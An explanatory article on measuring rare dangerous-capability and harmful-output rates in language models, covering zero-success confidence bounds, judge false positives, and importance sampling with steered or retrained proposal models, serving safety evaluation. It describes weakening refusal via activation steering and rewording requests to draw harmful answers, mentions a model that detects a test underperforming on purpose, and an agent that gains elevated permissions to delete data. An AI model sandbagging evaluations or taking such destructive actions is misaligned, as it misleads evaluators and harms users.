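# Estimating very small probabilities that an AI model succeeds at a dangerous task

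## What a success rate near zero means and how far sampling can measure it

AI developers and government institutes test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, before public release. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can fail a task on one run and pass the same task on the next. A probability is therefore the natural measure of its ability. An *attempt* is one independent run of a model on a task or a query (one input given to the model). A judge, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores each attempt as a success or a failure. The *per-attempt success rate*, p, is the probability that a single attempt succeeds.

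A few dozen attempts measure p tolerably well when it is 20% or 50%. The trouble starts when every attempt fails. A string of failures fits a model that can never do the task, and it also fits a model that does it once in ten thousand attempts. Those two models differ a good deal once many people can use them, because the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a probability p = 0.0001 of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k = 10,000 attempts is 63%. An evaluator who makes only 100 attempts with the same model has a 99% chance of seeing none.

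Much smaller rates can matter too. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that language models answer billions of queries a day. Yang, Mittal and colleagues argue in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) that with a billion users running AI agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure would occur repeatedly. How much a rare success helps someone with bad intentions depends on the task. If they can recognise a success and failed attempts have little downside, retrying turns a small p into a large chance of succeeding at least once, though it may not if each failure alerts a defender.

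### What a run of failures rules out

The obvious way to measure p is *naive sampling*, also called Monte Carlo sampling: run the unmodified model many times and count the successes. Suppose an evaluator makes n attempts and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and share the same p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which it has fallen to exactly 5%:

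(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any larger rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same expression for small medical trials, with a general error level α in place of 0.05, and solve it for the sample size. In their example, a drug causes hearing loss in 31% of patients. If seven patients receive a protective treatment alongside the drug and none loses hearing, the investigators can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

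When n is large, the bound is roughly 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, and urged surgeons to remember it whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero.

If all 100 attempts fail, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is 2.95%. Some software gives 3.6% for the same data, which is the upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, the standard exact interval for a proportion. The two-sided interval allows up to a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Only the upper end matters for safety, so the one-sided bound is the natural choice, but a report should state which it uses.

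The upper bound on the success rate falls slowly as attempts are added. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this bound to public safety benchmarks. If a model has no successes on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the upper bound is 0.57%. For the largest suite in the audit, with 2,100 items, it is 0.14%. Supporting a rate below one in 10,000 takes 29,956 attempts without a success, and supporting one below one in a million takes about three million. At ten dollars per attempt, which is possible for a long task, these would cost about $300,000 and $30 million.

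Even these numbers are optimistic, because they assume that no attempt succeeds. If a model's true rate is 0.00005, half the ceiling the evaluator hopes to establish, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 29,956 attempts without a success. In the other 78% of cases, the evaluator sees at least one success and has to run more attempts. A single success raises the requirement to about 47,000 attempts.

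Watching for several outcomes at once weakens the bound further. An evaluator who looks for twenty dangerous results and sees none cannot claim the 3/n bound for all twenty together, because the 5% risks of error add up. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses this problem, which statisticians call multiplicity. The crudest correction divides the 5% by twenty, which raises each bound from about 3/n to about 6/n.

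Kaur also asks how far a clean result should move someone's opinion. If a person thinks a model is equally likely to have a harm rate of 0.001 or half that, 520 harmless responses multiply the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77, moving them from 50:50 to about 44:56. The same number of harmless responses would move the odds even less if both rates were proportionally lower.

### Why ordinary error bars fail

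Most published error bars for model evaluations come from the central limit theorem, which holds that averages of many independent results follow a bell-shaped normal curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method. For an observed success rate q in n attempts, the 95% interval is q plus or minus 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n). If a model fails all of 100 attempts, q is 0 and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the model can never succeed.

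Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the CLT-based interval by simulation. They drew true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, generated many artificial evaluations from each, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over all rates, most of them far from zero, and coverage near zero is much worse. At a true rate of 0.001, about 90% of hundred-attempt evaluations contain no successes. The interval then contains only zero and misses the true rate, so coverage is under 10%. Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed data, does not help, because resampling a hundred failures yields only failures.

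Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a better approximation for proportions, and they consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. This is sound advice for general benchmarking, but less so for setting a safety ceiling after zero successes. The one-sided 95% Wilson bound for 0 successes in 100 attempts is 2.6%, yet a model with a true rate of 2.7% would fail all 100 attempts 6.5% of the time, more than the 5% that a 95% bound allows. The exact Clopper-Pearson bound falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is. It also leads to the rule of three, and Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) found in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that no other popular non-Bayesian method does.

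### What a Bayesian analysis adds, and what it assumes

To calculate the probability that p is small, which a confidence bound does not give, an analyst has to state a *prior*, a distribution that describes belief about p before the test, and update it on the results. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. After s successes and f failures, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + s, b + f). *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) starts from the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate as equally plausible. After n failures and no successes, this becomes Beta(1, n + 1), whose 95th percentile is close to 3/n, so in this case the Bayesian and exact bounds are nearly equal.

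The agreement is partly luck. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that other priors with an equal claim to neutrality give quite different answers when the event has never occurred. Its example is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 1.8%. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. A prior centred on that figure, with 95% of its weight below 0.75%, gives a ceiling of 0.11%, and the data from the 167 patients don't favour either ceiling over the other.

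The same thing happens with 100 failed attempts by an AI model, and the gap becomes more alarming when we try to predict what happens in deployment. The table shows the results for those 100 failures under the uniform prior, the Jeffreys prior (another standard "neutral" choice) and the contrast-agent prior.

| Prior for p | 95% upper limit after 0 of 100 | Chance of at least one success in the next 10,000 attempts |
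|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 2.9% | 99% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1.9% | 90% |
| Contrast agent, Beta(0.042, 27.96) | 0.16% | 17% |

Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should be open about what they know rather than use a neutral prior, which puts half its weight on rates above 50%. This is often practical in medicine, where an older drug provides a reference. For a new AI model, the obvious reference is its predecessor, but evaluators test the new model because they suspect it can do more. An informed prior can still be reasonable, but most of the conclusion then comes from the prior, so readers need to see it.

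### Estimating a small rate takes about ten successes

A ceiling may be enough for a decision to release a model. Comparing two models, or following a trend, needs an actual estimate. Naive sampling gives one without *bias*: averaged over many repetitions, the observed fraction of successes equals p. The question is how widely single estimates scatter. Beck and Zuev, who write for engineers estimating the chance that a building fails in an earthquake, give the relative error, which is the standard error divided by the true probability:

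√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

The precision of the estimate depends only on np, the expected number of successes. One expected success gives a relative error of 100%, ten give 32%, and a hundred give 10%. About ten successes is therefore a sensible minimum for a usable, though still rough, estimate. If 10 of 10,000 attempts succeed, the estimate is 0.001 and the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018, nearly a factor of four. If only one of 10,000 succeeds, the interval spans a factor of more than 200.

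Ten expected successes require 10/p attempts: 100,000 when p is 0.0001, and ten billion when p is one in a billion. Beck and Zuev note that the accuracy of naive sampling depends only on n and p, not on how complicated the event is or how many different routes lead to it. More efficient methods give up some of that robustness. Importance sampling, for example, draws from an altered model in which successes are common and reweights the results, and its estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model misses an important route.

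### Many attempts on few tasks

Everything so far treats the attempts as independent draws with a single p, but real evaluations rarely fit that description. An evaluator might have ten hacking tasks and run each a thousand times. If all 10,000 attempts fail, the formula gives a ceiling of 0.03%. That ceiling is correct for the average over those ten tasks, but not for hacking tasks in general.

Suppose the model succeeds 10% of the time on one task in a hundred and never on the others. Its average success rate is 0.1%, more than three times the supposed ceiling. There is a 90% chance that ten randomly chosen tasks include none the model can solve, in which case no number of attempts on them will produce a success. The evaluator has only ten observations from which to generalize to new tasks. Using the exact formula with n = 10, the evaluator can conclude only that the model could probably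 solve no more than 26% of new tasks at a rate that a thousand attempts would have exposed.

The example also shows why one average rate cannot represent a whole set of tasks. Putting 0.1% into 1 − (1 − p)^k predicts near-certain success over 10,000 attempts at any given task, but the model would never succeed at 99 tasks in 100. Forecasts of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, therefore need the spread of p across tasks as well as its mean.

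Miller divides the variance of an average score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from randomness in the answers. Repeated answers shrink only the second part. If question difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance. Treating repeated answers as new questions makes the error bars too small because the answers aren't independent. Treating related questions as independent causes the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one calculated by assuming independence.

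A common adjustment is to divide the total number of attempts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per group and ρ is the correlation between attempts in the same group. The result is the effective sample size. With m = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is about 101, so the evaluator's 10,000 attempts are equivalent to roughly 99 independent ones. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends a model that explicitly represents how success rates vary across groups. Bowyer and colleagues reach a similar view from simulations on grouped questions, in which only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave intervals with the right coverage at all sample sizes.

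Skilled human testing has the same problem. According to Kaur, an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, each based on the last reply, has carried out only one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different expert or a fresh random seed, and carrying nothing over.

### Errors by the judge

Running more attempts doesn't correct the error from a judge that sometimes marks failures as successes. Suppose a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and the judge marks one failure in 1,000 as a success. In a million attempts, the judge marks all 10 real successes and about 1,000 failures as successes. About 99% of the recorded successes are then false, and the measured rate is about 0.001, a hundred times too high. Ten million attempts would shrink the error bar, but the measured rate would still be about 0.001.

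The same arithmetic applies to screening for rare diseases. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a newborn, the daughter of one of its authors, who was the first to test positive for a genetic disorder after some 13,000 negative results, but turned out to be healthy. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. If the test misses no cases and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 13,000, a baby who tests positive has only a 4.9% chance of having the disorder. Missed cases matter much less than false positives in this calculation, since cutting the test's sensitivity from 100% to 90% lowers that chance only to 4.5%.

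In principle, the evaluator could measure the judge's error rate and subtract it, but the measurement would have to be very precise. To separate a true success rate of 0.00001 from a false-positive rate of 0.001, the evaluator must know the false-positive rate to well within 1% of its value. By Beck and Zuev's formula, even 1% precision requires ten million attempts already known to be failures, and the remaining uncertainty is as large as the true success rate.

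Checking every flag again takes far less work. Human reviewers can manage a thousand flags per million attempts, and some tasks allow a nearly error-free test, such as whether the model has submitted a secret string that it could only have found by breaking in. But Smith and colleagues point out that once a test is very accurate, human error may become the main source of mistakes, and this presumably applies to tired reviewers of model transcripts too. Rechecking flags also doesn't find successes that the judge missed, so if the judge catches only half of all successes, every upper bound doubles.

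These errors affect how to read published results. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models, sampled 10,000 answers to each request, and used a fine-tuned model to judge the answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the share of requests with at least one answer judged harmful rose from 1.6%, when the model gave only its most likely answer, to 74.0% with 10,000 samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would have marked 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. The result for another model, Olmo-3-7B, is somewhat reassuring, because only 17.9% of requests had any answer flagged. If false flags fell evenly across requests, the judge wrongly flagged at most about 2 in 100,000 of that model's answers. This doesn't show that the judge did as well on Llama's answers, and Angell and colleagues list the judge as a possible source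 of error.

### What varies between attempts

Even with many attempts and a good judge, a value of p has no clear meaning unless we know which of four things changed from one attempt to the next.

The first is the model's output, which varies randomly while the query stays fixed, word for word. The chance that a single answer to the fixed query shows the target behaviour is the query's *elicitation probability*, which both Yang and colleagues and Angell and colleagues set out to estimate.

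The query may also vary, as when many users ask for the same thing in their own words. Angell and colleagues had a model rewrite harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B was 0.0002 with the original wording and 0.45 with the worst rewrite. The second figure is likely to be somewhat inflated because it is the highest of 25 estimates, but noise does not explain a two-thousandfold difference.

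Reports do not always distinguish the share of prompts that draw a harmful response from the share of responses that are harmful. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card counted prompts, so readers cannot calculate the share of harmful responses, which is what users would encounter.

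Tasks and model generations also vary. A new task requires different steps and perhaps different skills, so results from ten tasks are little help in predicting the result on an eleventh. Predicting across model generations is harder still, because sampling from today's model can't measure its successor's success rate. Any forecast has to assume how success rates change as models improve.

### Capability and propensity

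The success rate p can be tiny because a model has low *capability* (what it can do when it tries) or low *propensity* (how often it does something when nobody pushes it to). One model may know how to write a fraudulent email but refuse 9,999 times in 10,000, while another may try to break into a network every time and succeed once in 10,000. Naive sampling gives the same estimate, 0.0001, for both models.

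Refusal and lack of skill call for different responses. Rewording a request can overcome a refusal, as the rewritten requests show. Paraphrasing doesn't teach a model a skill, so the low rate for the original wording reflected reluctance. Lack of skill is harder to overcome, because better prompts or tools may help somewhat, but a task with many difficult steps will usually stay difficult. Evidence about rare harmful outputs therefore doesn't automatically apply to rare successes at hard tasks, even where the statistics are identical.

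Kaur argues that the observed rate depends on the model, the tester's prompting, the scoring rule, the threat being considered and the sampling procedure. One reproduced success is strong evidence that the model can produce a result under some prompting, but a run with no successes is almost no evidence that it can't, because a capable model that rarely shows the behaviour would also produce such a run. On hard tasks, though, one success can show that success is possible without showing much skill, as when a program that guesses six-digit codes eventually opens a lock. For such tasks, the useful quantity is p under the best prompting and tools the evaluator can find.

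Trying harder to draw out the behaviour can therefore provide more evidence than taking more samples. In Kaur's example, a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.001. This comparison depends on the 90% figure, which Kaur proposes measuring on a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur notes that developers often build such models but almost never report the result. The figure may still not apply to other models, because a model that detects a test can underperform on purpose.

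## Importance sampling: estimating rare outputs from an altered model

A developer may build a deliberately unsafe model to check whether its tests would catch one. The same model can help measure how often the ordinary model misbehaves. The unsafe model produces bad outputs far more often than the ordinary model, but the evaluator can correct for this by calculating the probability of each output under both models. The evaluator then divides each bad output's contribution by how many times likelier it was under the unsafe model. This method is called *importance sampling*, and the altered model is called the *proposal model*.

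Researchers can estimate a rate of one in a million from a few hundred outputs if they have a good proposal model. A poor proposal model may give an estimate that is far too low but still looks precise. So far, researchers have tested the method on unwanted outputs, such as harmful answers, rather than on rare successes at hard tasks.

### How the reweighting works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole output y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the query and the tokens before it. Call this product P(y) for the original model and Q(y) for the proposal, and let S(y) be 1 if the output shows the target behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The success rate p for a fixed query is the total probability of all outputs that show the behaviour:

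p = Σ P(y) S(y) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × S(y).

The second sum multiplies and divides each term by Q(y). This changes nothing, provided the proposal could write every successful output that the original could. But the sum is now an average over outputs from the proposal, so the evaluator can draw n of them and compute

estimate of p = (1/n) × Σ w(yᵢ) S(yᵢ), where w(y) = P(y)/Q(y).

The weight w(y) is itself a product, with one ratio for each token:

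w(y) = ∏ P(tokenⱼ | query, earlier tokens) / Q(tokenⱼ | query, earlier tokens).

Suppose the three tokens of a short output have probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.2 under the original model, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.25 under the proposal. The ratios are 0.0025, 1 and 0.8, and their product, 0.002, is the weight. The proposal generates this output 500 times as often as the original, so each appearance counts as 1/500 of a success.

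The estimate is unbiased, however crude the proposal. Proposals differ in how widely single estimates scatter around the true value.

### What makes a proposal efficient

Yang and colleagues split the scatter into two parts. In the notation used here, their formula for the squared relative error is

(1/n) × [(1 − h)/h + D/h].

The hit rate h is the share of the proposal's outputs that show the behaviour. D is the variance of the weights among those hits divided by the square of their mean, and it measures how uneven the weights are. If the proposal is the original model itself, h equals p, D is zero, and the formula reduces to the one for naive sampling.

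Suppose the true rate is one in a million, and a quarter of the proposal's outputs show the behaviour, all with the same weight. The bracket is then 3, so 300 outputs give a relative error of 10%. Naive sampling needs about 100 million outputs for the same error. Uneven weights reduce this advantage. If D is 3 instead of zero, the evaluator needs 1,500 outputs.

An ideal proposal would produce only successful outputs, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal p, so a single output would give p exactly. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing p, but a useful proposal approximates it by making success common while keeping the original model's relative probabilities for the different ways of succeeding.

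### When the proposal misses a route

Now suppose the original model can reach the behaviour by two routes, each with probability 0.0000005, so the true rate is still one in a million. The proposal takes the first route in a quarter of its outputs, but takes the second no more often than the original does. In 300 outputs, the evaluator sees about 75 successes by the first route, all with the same weight, and almost certainly none by the second. The estimate is about half the true rate, with an apparent relative error of 10%.

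This estimator is still unbiased, but only because occasional large overestimates offset its usual underestimates. About one run in 6,700 includes an output from the second route. That output has a weight of 1, which raises the estimate to about 0.0033, more than 3,000 times the true rate. By the formula, a true relative error of 10% would take about 50 million outputs, hardly better than naive sampling. If the proposal took the second route a hundred times less often than the original, the same accuracy would take five billion outputs, 50 times as many as naive sampling needs.

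The standard check on importance sampling, the *effective sample size*, doesn't catch this. It falls when a few large weights dominate the total, but all 75 observed weights in the example are equal, so the effective sample size among the hits looks perfect. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator can't use the observed weights to confirm coverage of routes that never appeared. Measuring D directly has the same problem, because the largest contributions to D come from outputs that the proposal hardly ever writes. A small batch therefore underestimates D most when the coverage is worst.

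Importance sampling gives better evidence that a rate is high than that it is low. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that can't be negative exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time, so dividing the estimate by 20 gives a 95% lower bound on the rate, whatever the proposal distribution. No equivalent rule gives an upper bound, which a safety claim needs.

A partial safeguard is to draw half the outputs from the original model and half from the altered one, then weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its average probability under the two models. No weight can then exceed 2, which prevents the extreme overestimates, and the method never needs more than about twice as many outputs as naive sampling. But it finds the missing route no sooner than naive sampling does.

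### Harmful answers from five open models

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on the 313 harmful requests described earlier, which come from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They used their 10,000 ordinary answers to each request as the reference. The five models were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B. Their developers had trained all five to refuse such requests.

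They made their proposals by *activation steering*, which changes the numbers inside the network as it writes, here to weaken its tendency to refuse. Steering raises the hit rate h, but strong steering also makes the text less like the original model's, which raises D. Two further adjustments therefore make the proposal more like the original model.

The first is mixing, which averages the steered model's next-token probabilities with the original's. The proposal can then produce any output the original can, as the identity requires. But mixing at every token limits the weight much less than mixing the probabilities of whole outputs would. With equal shares, the weight can double at each token, so over 100 tokens it could in theory reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

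The other adjustment is to switch to the original model after a set number of tokens. Every ratio after the switch is 1, so only the opening of the answer affects the weight. This suits refusals because models usually begin them in the first few words of an answer.

Angell and colleagues chose the strength of each adjustment with the *cross-entropy method*. They sampled answers using randomly chosen settings, then picked the setting that gave the harmful answers the highest average log probability, with each answer weighted by its importance weight. This setting is the closest match to the ideal proposal among those considered. They tuned it on 10% of the requests and used it for all of them. On every model, it gave a lower mean squared error than the other steering strengths they tried.

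With 1,000 proposal answers per request, the estimates generally agreed with the references. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive sampling and can estimate rates near 0.0001 from 500 samples.

The evidence for the saving is good at moderate rates but weak at the lowest ones. A reference rate of 0.0001 is based on a single harmful answer in 10,000. By the ten-success standard, the references are usable only above about 0.001, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the low ones are noisy.

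They also excluded every request with a reference of zero, which would be about 257 of the 313 requests for Olmo-3-7B and about 228 for Phi-4. These tend to be the requests with the rarest harmful answers, where a better method would help most. The exclusion also distorts the comparison for the remaining requests. A request with a true rate of 0.00002 has an 18% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, and if it does, its reference is at least five times the true rate.

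Some estimates are far too small to check against the references. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method estimates that Phi-4 has a rate of five in a trillion. This may be right, but the estimate would also be tiny if the proposal produced only harmful answers that Phi-4 would almost never write and missed the more natural ones.

The judge's false alarms also inflate importance sampling estimates. If a quarter of the proposal's answers are harmful, the harmless ones have an average weight of about 1.3. One false alarm among 1,000 answers then typically adds about 0.0013 to the estimate, which is thirteen times a true rate of 0.0001.

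The approach also works for behaviors other than refusal. Angell and colleagues tested it on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), using 20 innocent but leading questions for each. One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an animal that doesn't exist. On both models they tried, importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behavior.

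### Training a proposal on events with known probabilities

To avoid weak reference values, Yang and colleagues chose events whose probability they could calculate accurately. In most of their tests, the event was a particular token appearing somewhere in the model's continuation of a simple story prompt. They used GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion.

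A token with a probability of one in a billion will almost never appear in an ordinary output, but at every step the model computes the probability that it will write that token next. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that it appears at all. With this method, about a million ordinary outputs gave reference values with a relative error of around 1% for the rarest events. Counting appearances would take about 100 billion outputs to reach a relative error of 10%.

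Events like these are useful for testing importance sampling because their probabilities are known, so the estimates can be checked. The shortcut works better than importance sampling for these events, but no such shortcut exists for a dangerous action by an AI agent.

*Iterative Unalignment*, the method tested, trains the proposal by changing the model's weights. It uses a *surrogate*, a graded signal that rises as the event becomes more likely, so it doesn't need examples of the event. For a rare token, the surrogate is the token's average log probability over all steps, which is available even when the model never writes the token.

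The evaluator trains the proposal for 300 rounds. In each round, the evaluator draws 128 outputs from the current proposal, then adjusts the proposal to raise the surrogate, with a penalty for moving away from the original model's next-token probabilities. The penalty grows when the observed weights become too uneven and shrinks when they are more even than necessary. After training, the evaluator freezes the proposal and draws fresh outputs for the estimate.

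If the penalty is too small, the proposal produces the event in only a few easy ways, and the estimates come out much too low. The proposal rarely produces the event at all if the penalty is too large.

The full test covered 319 events, with probabilities down to about one in a billion. On GPT-2 Small, Iterative Unalignment cut total computation, including training, by a factor of more than 800 for tokens with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. This held for outputs of 10, 30 and 50 tokens. For 50-token outputs, getting 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability took about 37 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 25 days for naive sampling.

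Even a target as loose as a factor of ten isn't always met with few samples. With 128 outputs per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than one in 10 million averaged about 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of roughly 15. An event with a true rate of one in 100 million might be estimated at one in 1.5 billion or one in 7 million. Such an estimate is still informative when the alternative is an upper bound of 3/n, but it can't distinguish two models whose rates differ by a factor of three.

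The gains also shrink for more complicated events. One set of tests required three tokens to appear in a given order, and another required three tokens in any order. The table gives the rarest event of each kind.

| Event on GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | True rate | Saving in samples | Saving in computing cost, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tokens in a given order | 0.00000125 | 2,090 times | 35 times |
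| Three tokens in any order | 0.00000372 | 196 times | 11 times |

Allowing any order creates more routes that the proposal has to cover. For the ordered events, naive sampling still took less compute overall at a rate of one in 10,000, because training takes as much compute as generating about 46,000 ordinary outputs. The gains were also smaller on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2 Small, and Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2's larger vocabulary may be part of the reason. Both results suggest that the importance weights may be harder to control for larger models and more complex events.

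They also tried using the cross-entropy method to train the proposal, rather than just to choose its settings. The method repeatedly moves the proposal towards the outputs with the highest surrogate scores. On outputs of 50 tokens, it gave no measurable gain over naive sampling for the rare tokens. Rewarding the best outputs so far either failed to make the event common enough or concentrated the proposal on too few of the ways the event can occur.

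### Finding a surrogate for a realistic event

A surrogate for a real failure would be harder to design than one for a token. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A training signal for the whole sequence may be hard to construct, but the delete command is a necessary part of it and could serve as the signal alone. Training on that signal would also produce many attempts without the right permissions, which waste samples but do no other harm because the judge scores them as failed attempts.

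The opposite mistake is the dangerous one because it can make the estimate too low, for the same reason as in the two-route example. If the agent could destroy the data by overwriting it, but the surrogate rewards only commands that delete it, the proposal may never sample the overwriting route.

In a small test of such mismatches, Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of related events using a proposal trained to produce the token "connect". The error was lowest when the event was exactly that token, and higher when other tokens also counted or when the event required additional tokens.

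### Sampling without a separate proposal model

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) borrows a technique from computational chemistry that leaves the model unchanged. The procedure starts with an ordinary completion, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It always keeps a new version that scores higher on the property of interest, and it keeps a lower-scoring one with a probability that depends on the size of the drop. Repeating this many times produces a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which each completion depends only on the one before, and the chain gradually moves towards extreme scores.

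This is still a form of importance sampling, because the chain's bias toward high scores is known and can be corrected. Dorman and colleagues ran chains with ten strengths of bias and combined them to recover the original probabilities. The original model's probability for each completion cancels out of the weights, so the evaluator needs only the completions and their scores.

They tested it on TinyStories-8M, a model with a few million parameters that writes children's stories. The two scores were the log probability of a 100-token completion and its reading difficulty under a standard formula. With a similar number of generated tokens, the chains reached values with probabilities orders of magnitude below what 4.2 million direct samples could measure. Many of the "stories" that scored as hardest to read were strings of repeated syllables, which the model still gave a high probability.

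No independent reference exists for these rare scores, so Dorman and colleagues compared their results with those from half as many steps. Some of the rarest estimates changed by nearly their own value. They conclude that these estimates are probably right to within a factor of ten.

Yang and colleagues ran the same method on five token events for which they had references, and gave it 1.38 times as much compute as Iterative Unalignment.

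| Token | Reference | Iterative Unalignment | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 0.000616 | 0.000619 | 0.000600 |
| atten | 0.0000115 | 0.0000075 | 0.0000074 |
| iminary | 0.0000018 | 0.0000024 | 0 |
| sembly | 0.00000012 | 0.00000009 | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 0.000000014 | 0.000000013 | 0 |

Both methods did well on the two more common tokens. For the three tokens rarer than about one in 100,000, the chains never produced the event. The chains could still pass the standard convergence check, which compares separate chains with each other, because chains that all miss the same region agree.

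The rival method's developers ran this comparison with a fixed schedule that they didn't tune to each event, so stronger preferences or longer chains might have found the rarer tokens. Still, the failure is consistent with how the chains work. A chain that rewrites endings at random finds the rare token only by chance, whereas training can raise that token's probability at every step.

*Twisted sequential Monte Carlo* extends many partial outputs at once, regularly copying the promising ones and dropping the rest. Yang and colleagues tried a version that judged promise by looking two tokens ahead. On ten events with probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion, it did slightly worse than naive sampling because repeated copying left too few distinct outputs. They did not test versions that use learned scores instead of the short look-ahead, partly because training those scores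 on a yes-or-no event requires examples of that event.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that tries to keep the population diverse. It sorts partial outputs into groups that seem similarly likely to reach the event, and gives each group roughly the same number of continuations. The outputs continued from a group split its probability equally, so if a group has a total weight of 0.01 and the method continues ten outputs from it, each has a weight of 0.001. The original model generates all the text.

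Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the groups are drawn, and report better efficiency than naive sampling on safety-related tasks in both small and large models. The evaluator can change the definition of the event afterwards and reuse the same outputs. Reusing outputs from a trained proposal is risky because the proposal may not cover the new event. As with every method here, a run can still miss an important route even though the estimate is unbiased. If the groups don't separate promising outputs from the rest, the method has little advantage over naive sampling.

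### Access, long runs and hard tasks

Steering and retraining require the model's weights, and the evaluator also needs the original model's probability for each token in the output. A developer has all of this, but an outside evaluator with ordinary access to a commercial model usually does not. The Markov chain method requires less access, but the evaluator must still be able to give the model a partial answer and have it continue. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses models whose weights are unavailable.

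Output length is a harder problem for agents, because the weight is a product of the token ratios and small mismatches accumulate. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, a typical mismatch of about 5%. With a hit rate of a quarter, reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 410 outputs if each is 100 tokens long, and about 4,800 if each is 1,000 tokens long. At 10,000 tokens, which is not long for an agent, it takes about 30 trillion outputs, far more than naive sampling needs for a rate of one in a million.

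Real mismatches won't follow this simple pattern, and some features of agent tasks help. Text from a user or a tool has the same probability under both models given the same earlier steps, so it cancels out of the weight. An evaluator might also alter the model only at a few important decisions. But the model's private reasoning does count toward the weight, even if the judge reads only the final answer. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and multi-turn conversations but tested neither. The longest outputs in Yang and colleagues' tests had 50 tokens.

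The methods also need a way to find the behaviour. Angell and colleagues used examples of harmful and harmless requests to build the steering, and harmful answers to tune it. Yang and colleagues needed a surrogate, and Dorman and colleagues note that a property that is nearly always absent requires one that varies smoothly. This is manageable for a model that refuses, because the model already has the ability and the proposal only has to elicit it. When a model fails because a task is too hard, nobody knows of a simple adjustment that would make it succeed a quarter of the time.

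The evaluator could give the model a hint by showing it part of the solution, collect its successful attempts, and then calculate how likely the same model was to write each of them without the hint. In principle this is ordinary importance sampling, with the hinted model as the proposal. But a model with a hint will tend to go straight to the answer, while the same model without one might get there by trial and error, in ways that the hinted attempts seldom include. The estimate would then usually be too low, which makes the model seem safer than it is.

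## Rare inputs and multilevel splitting in small transformers

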